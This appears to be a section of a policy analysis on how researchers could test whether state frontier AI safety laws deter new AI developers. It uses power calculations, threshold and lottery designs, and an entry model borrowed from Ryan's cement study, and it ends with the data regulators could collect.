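The example shows how a company could satisfy a documentation rule while leaving most of the danger in place. Its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes an audit that eliminates the harm completely, so it cannot predict how much an actual audit would reduce the harm.

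The state AI laws leave some room for capture because each developer writes its own safety framework. The laws' modest duties could reflect industry pressure or lawmakers' caution about a new technology. Even if industry pressure did shape them, duties this modest may do little to keep entrants out. The worst combination would be enough paperwork to burden small developers and too little checking to make large ones safer.

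Removing duties would therefore be the wrong response to some kinds of capture. An independent audit would make a weak documentation rule more effective, but it would also add a fixed cost that small developers would need help paying. Burnat and Davidson's model also gives some support to Sacks's preference for liability, since penalties that depend on actual harm work even when the company controls the other evidence. Liability requires little spending before a developer enters the market, but it deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a start-up with few assets could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

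## What study could settle the question

Critics of a rule have to show that it keeps competitors out, whether it favours incumbents by design or by accident. The obvious test, counting new frontier developers before and after the rule takes effect, would take decades because so few companies enter this market.

### Too few entrants to count

Suppose that, on average, two developers enter each year before a rule and one enters each year after it. If companies enter independently of one another, the number entering in t years follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With t years of data on each side of the rule, the expected number of entrants is 2t before it and t after it. The difference between the two counts has a mean of t, a variance of 2t + t = 3t, and a standard deviation of √(3t).

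Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a change where there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the "power" of the test). For that, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

t = 2.80 × √(3t), so t = 2.80² × 3 ≈ 23.5.

The study would need about 24 years of data on each side of the law's effective date. For California's law, which took effect in January 2026, that means data from 2002 to 2050. This formula is an approximation, and *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Two Poisson Rates* notes that an exact test, which guarantees the stated power, needs even more data.

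| Entrants a year before the rule | Entrants a year after it | Years of data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.8 | About 750 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.4 |

Counting new frontier developers would reveal a rule's effect within a few years only if the rule stopped entry altogether. Counting all AI start-ups would give a quicker answer, but the frontier laws cover very few of them.

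The number of developers training models with more than 10^26 operations should rise whatever the laws do, so counting them would be misleading. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives scenarios for 2030 that range from 61 to 528 such models. A better definition of the frontier would be relative to the largest model, for example by including any model trained with at least a tenth as much computing. But Epoch AI found a historical median of only three models a year that met this definition.

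### No clean before and after

A difference-in-differences study would need an unaffected market, but the three state laws amount to a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Even a perfect comparison market would add noise, because the calculation would involve four small counts instead of two. If two developers a year entered that market throughout, the variance would be 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 for each year of data, and the study would need 2.80² × 7 ≈ 55 years of data both before and after the laws.

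Founders also react to rules before they take effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), but the act takes effect only in January 2027. The amendments replaced a computing threshold for the heavier duties with the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A founder planning a company in January 2026 was therefore preparing for the version before these amendments. By November a second bill was under discussion, with state-licensed audits and possible limits on computing (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). If entry falls in 2027, founders may be reacting to this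 second bill rather than to the RAISE Act.

Computing prices are a larger problem. The hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026)). For a company renting 10,000 of these chips, the increase comes to

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $0.65 ≈ $57 million a year.

That is more than ten times the middle compliance cost of $5 million assumed earlier, and it came in the same months as California's law. By late November 2026, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A before-and-after comparison could therefore give almost any answer, depending on the months chosen.

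### Measuring costs and plans near a threshold

Small samples are less of a problem for spending, staffing and training plans, because every developer supplies a figure each year whether or not anyone enters. To detect a difference Δ in an outcome with standard deviation σ, each group needs about

2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)²

firms. If the heavier duties raised compliance spending by two standard deviations, four firms on each side of the threshold would be enough, or five or six after a correction for small samples. A difference of half a standard deviation would take 63. So this design could find a large burden and miss a small one, which is acceptable when the worry is that the burden is large enough to deter entry.

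In the United States, most of the state duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so researchers would compare developers somewhat below and above that threshold. They would compare compliance spending, legal and safety staff, and the size and date of the next planned training run. They would need to collect those plans confidentially and in advance, because a developer that shrank a training run to avoid a rule might later say it had always wanted the smaller run. In Europe, researchers would make the same comparison around the threshold of 10^25 operations.

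Developers on the two sides of the line may differ in other ways. A company with $600 million in revenue may be growing faster than one with $400 million, and some companies may deliberately stay just below the line. Following the same company as it crosses would be more reliable. Researchers could do this with the Illinois audit duty, which begins in 2028, because it will apply to each developer that becomes large after that 90 days after it does so, giving these developers different start dates.

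Some of the data already exist. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of computing use for five of the top developers. Neither source separates what a company spends only because of a rule from its other spending.

### Audited costs by firm size

For that, an independent accountant would have to check invoices, payroll and time records at developers of different sizes, using one definition of compliance cost. The result would fit a simple equation:

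ln C = a + b ln Y,

where C is the compliance cost and Y is the developer's total spending. If b is 0, every developer pays the same amount. If b is 1, every developer pays the same share. The Future Society's estimates, in which compliance cost rises 1.7-fold while development cost rises 33-fold, imply a b of about 0.15. Those were forecasts, and nobody has yet calculated b from actual accounts.

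The accountant would also have to leave out work the developer would have done anyway, such as its usual model cards. Budgets and documents from before the laws would give a baseline for the incumbents. A new developer has no such history, so researchers might use what similar companies did before 2026 as the baseline.

A low b is not enough to support the critics. Suppose a developer spending $1 billion pays $3 million for compliance and one spending $20 billion pays $6 million. Then b is only 0.23, and the smaller developer pays ten times as much as a share of its spending (0.3% against 0.03%). But very few companies would give up a billion-dollar project over an added cost of 0.3%.

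### Projects that founders abandoned

Companies that never entered the market are the hardest to study, and a survey is probably the only way to reach them. It should draw its sample from investors' records of the proposals they received, because founders who volunteer for a survey about regulation may have strong views on it. Researchers could then ask the founder and the investor separately about the same project. They would look for cases where investors offered enough to cover computing and staff, but not compliance as well.

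Both have reasons to exaggerate. It's more comfortable to blame a law than to admit that nobody wanted the product. Several checks would help:

- Ask an open question about why the project ended before mentioning regulation.
- Ask for budgets, emails or investment memos written before the decision.
- Compare the compliance cost a founder expected with audited costs at developers of a similar size.
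- Put the same questions to founders whose planned models fell well below every threshold. If they blame the frontier laws just as often, the answers reflect opinion more than experience.

A founder who wrongly expected to pay $50 million may have given up even if audited costs were much lower. In that case, clearer guidance might have done more good than a lighter rule.

A survey of this kind could show that deterrence happens but could not easily rule it out. If researchers examined 30 abandoned projects and found that a rule had stopped none of them, the true share of projects stopped by a rule could still be almost 10%, because at that share about one in twenty samples of 30 would include no such projects.

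An experiment would produce more data by asking investors to rate invented proposals that differed at random in computing cost, team, expected revenue and regulatory burden. A hundred investors rating ten proposals each would give 1,000 judgements, enough to estimate how much extra return they want for an extra $5 million in compliance cost or a 60-day wait. Because the investors would not be risking money, their answers would be more useful for comparing the two burdens than for predicting how many companies each burden would deter.

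### Using different start dates

The duties in the three state laws start at different times between January 2026 and January 2028. Because the same developers sell in all three states, researchers can't easily use these dates to compare companies under a rule with companies not yet under it, as they normally would when a rule starts at different times in different places. The dates are more useful for separating the cost of one duty from another. For example, if costs jumped in early 2028 at developers that had complied with California's law for two years, the increase would mostly reflect the Illinois audit.

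Researchers can compare developers that become large in different years, but they should compare each one only with developers that have not yet started audits. Suppose the audit costs a developer $2 million in its first year and $4 million in its second, and that developer A starts audits in 2028 and developer B in 2029. Between those years, A's cost rises from $2 million to $4 million and B's rises from zero to $2 million. A difference-in-differences calculation that used A as the comparison for B would subtract one $2 million increase from the other and put the cost of the audit at zero.

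A lottery would give better evidence than any of these dates. A regulator with ten covered developers could pick five at random to undergo a new audit in its first year. There are 252 ways to pick the five, so if the audit had no effect on release times, the chance that the audited developers would have the five longest delays would be 1 in 252. The drawback is that the other five would go unaudited for that year.

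A lottery for subsidies avoids this and could directly test whether compliance costs deter entry. If more small developers applied for free audits than the budget could cover, the regulator could choose among them at random and compare how many in each group later released a model. To detect a rise in the release rate from 20% to 50%, it would need about 36 applicants in each group. There are probably not 72 would-be frontier developers, so the scheme would have to include makers of smaller models.

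### What Ryan did with cement

With a structural model, researchers estimate the costs and profits that would explain firms' decisions, then predict what the same firms would have done under a different rule. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) is the best-known example in this area. It studies the American cement industry, where a few plants supply each region because cement is heavy and expensive to transport relative to its price.

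The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required a company building a new cement plant to pass an additional environmental certification. Industry sources put the cost at $5–10 million per plant. New emission limits came 12 years later, so the amendments did not immediately change the cost of making cement. In 27 regional markets between 1980 and 1998, 15 plants opened before the amendments and four afterwards.

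The fall alone proves little, because exits also dropped, from 51 to 6, which left fewer gaps for newcomers. Ryan needed to know what opening a plant was worth, and worked it out in stages:

1. He estimated demand and production costs, which gave each plant's profit against any set of competitors.
2. He described how the chance that a firm would enter, leave or expand depended on the capacity already in the market, and whether it changed after 1990.
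3. He found the costs of expanding and leaving that made this behaviour more profitable than the alternatives.
4. He simulated many possible futures to calculate V, the value of entering a given market before paying the entry cost.
5. He found the entry costs that would produce the observed rate of entry.

In the last stage, each potential entrant has its own entry cost, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It enters if that cost is below V, so

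P(entry) = Φ((V − μ)/s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If entry falls and V has not fallen enough to explain it, μ must have risen. Ryan's estimate of μ rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million, while s stayed near $100 million. In a market where entering was worth $50 million, the chance of entry would fall from 9.6% to 3.8%.

He then simulated a typical market with two incumbents and two potential entrants. With the higher entry cost, all four firms were active 39% of the time instead of 66%, and the price was about 2% higher. The incumbents' combined profit rose by 4%, though this increase was not quite significant at the 5% level. A conventional study, which adds up the cost of equipment and permits, would have shown the incumbents losing money.

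The estimated rise of roughly $40 million in the entry cost is at least four times the industry's figure. Delay and legal risk might explain the gap, but so might sampling error. The standard error is $21 million, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from a few million dollars to more than $80 million, a range that includes the industry's figure. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made entry more expensive after 1990, not just the law. Adams and Gramlich's 2010 term for banking has the same problem.

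### An entry model for AI

Ryan had 27 markets, while frontier developers compete in something close to one. He also assumed that demand was not growing and that firms expected the new rules to be permanent. Neither assumption would be reasonable for AI. An AI version would need data on

- each developer's prices, revenue and cost of serving customers, to estimate profits
- spending on computing, staff and data for each model, with the price of computing at the time
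- the dates of entries, exits and major training runs
- how much money would-be entrants sought and how much investors offered
- compliance costs and waiting times
- which future rules developers and investors expected.

Researchers should put the audited cost into the model and use the model only to predict how firms would respond. There are too few entrants to infer the rule's cost from the fall in entry, as Ryan did. Researchers could also use the model to vary the price of computing separately, which they can't do by simply comparing years. The prediction would still depend on assumptions about how developers compete, so they should publish results under several sets of assumptions.

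The table matches each study design to the four steps in the critics' argument: the rule imposes a cost, the cost burdens entrants more than incumbents, some entrants stay out, and frontier development becomes more concentrated.

| Design | Link tested | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers near a threshold | Cost; partly entry, through growth | Those above spend much more on compliance and plan smaller or later training runs | Similar spending and plans on both sides |
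| Audited costs by size | Cost; weight on entrants | b near 0, and a cost that is a large share of a small developer's spending | b near 1, or a negligible cost for everyone |
| Survey of abandoned projects | Entry | Documented cases in which the funding gap was smaller than the compliance cost | Funding gaps many times the compliance cost |
| Different start dates | Cost; partly entry, through delays | Costs and release times jump as each duty begins | No change as duties begin |
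| Lottery for free audits | Entry | Winners release models more often | Winners and losers do equally well |
| Structural model | Entry; concentration | Audited costs remove a whole firm or clearly raise the leaders' shares | Audited costs remove a small fraction of a firm |

A clear failure at any one link is enough to reject the claim for a given rule, so the audit of costs is the best place to start. If it showed that small developers spent 0.1% of their budgets on compliance and did not have to wait for permission, the more elaborate studies would hardly be worth doing.

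### What regulators could collect now

Most of the necessary figures are cheap to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct later. Regulators could ask each developer for

- hours spent on each duty, divided into work it already did and work the law added
- fees paid to auditors, lawyers and outside testers, and the number of days the auditors worked
- the dates on which it finished training, completed its safety tests and released the model
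- the dates of each filing, each question from the regulator and each decision
- revenue, staff and total spending, in broad bands
- the computing planned for its next model, also in bands and in confidence.

If the form took 40 hours a year to fill in, it would cost a developer $8,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier.

New York may not need a new law to collect data on compliance hours and fees, because its large frontier developers must already file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office" (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Developers renew the statement only every two years unless something material changes, so the quarterly risk summaries that Illinois requires from large developers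 might be a better way to collect the data (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Virginia has ordered officials to study the feasibility and impact of independent verification (DLA Piper, 2026), and they could include audit prices in that study.

One state's figures would cover very few companies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could share cost data through the same platform. A larger gap is that developers with less than $500 million in revenue file almost nothing, and their costs matter most to this question. Regulators could pay them to take part, since requiring them to report would add to the costs being studied.

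### Which results would change policy

The right remedy depends on which cost turns out to be high. If small developers mostly spend money on paperwork, an exemption or a higher threshold would remove that burden, probably with little loss of safety. The state laws already do much of this, so the finding would matter more in Europe.

If most of the cost lies in creating tests, a shared testing facility would be a better remedy than an exemption, because developers would still be tested. Suppose a test for weapons-related capabilities costs $3 million to develop and $200,000 to run. Ten developers working alone would pay $32 million in total, but only $5 million if they shared the test.

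If auditors charge about the same whatever the client's size, the case for subsidised audits is strong. Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, so a subsidy would mainly help those just above the threshold. It would matter much more under a law that extended audits to start-ups.

Justifying lighter duties for everyone would also require evidence of how much each duty improves safety, which none of these studies measures. A high cost that deters entry justifies removing a duty only if the duty does little for safety. Regulators could begin by recording how often each duty uncovers a problem that the developer then fixes.

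If the filing dates showed that delay was the main burden, none of these remedies would help much. Regulators would need more reviewers, published criteria and a deadline for each decision.
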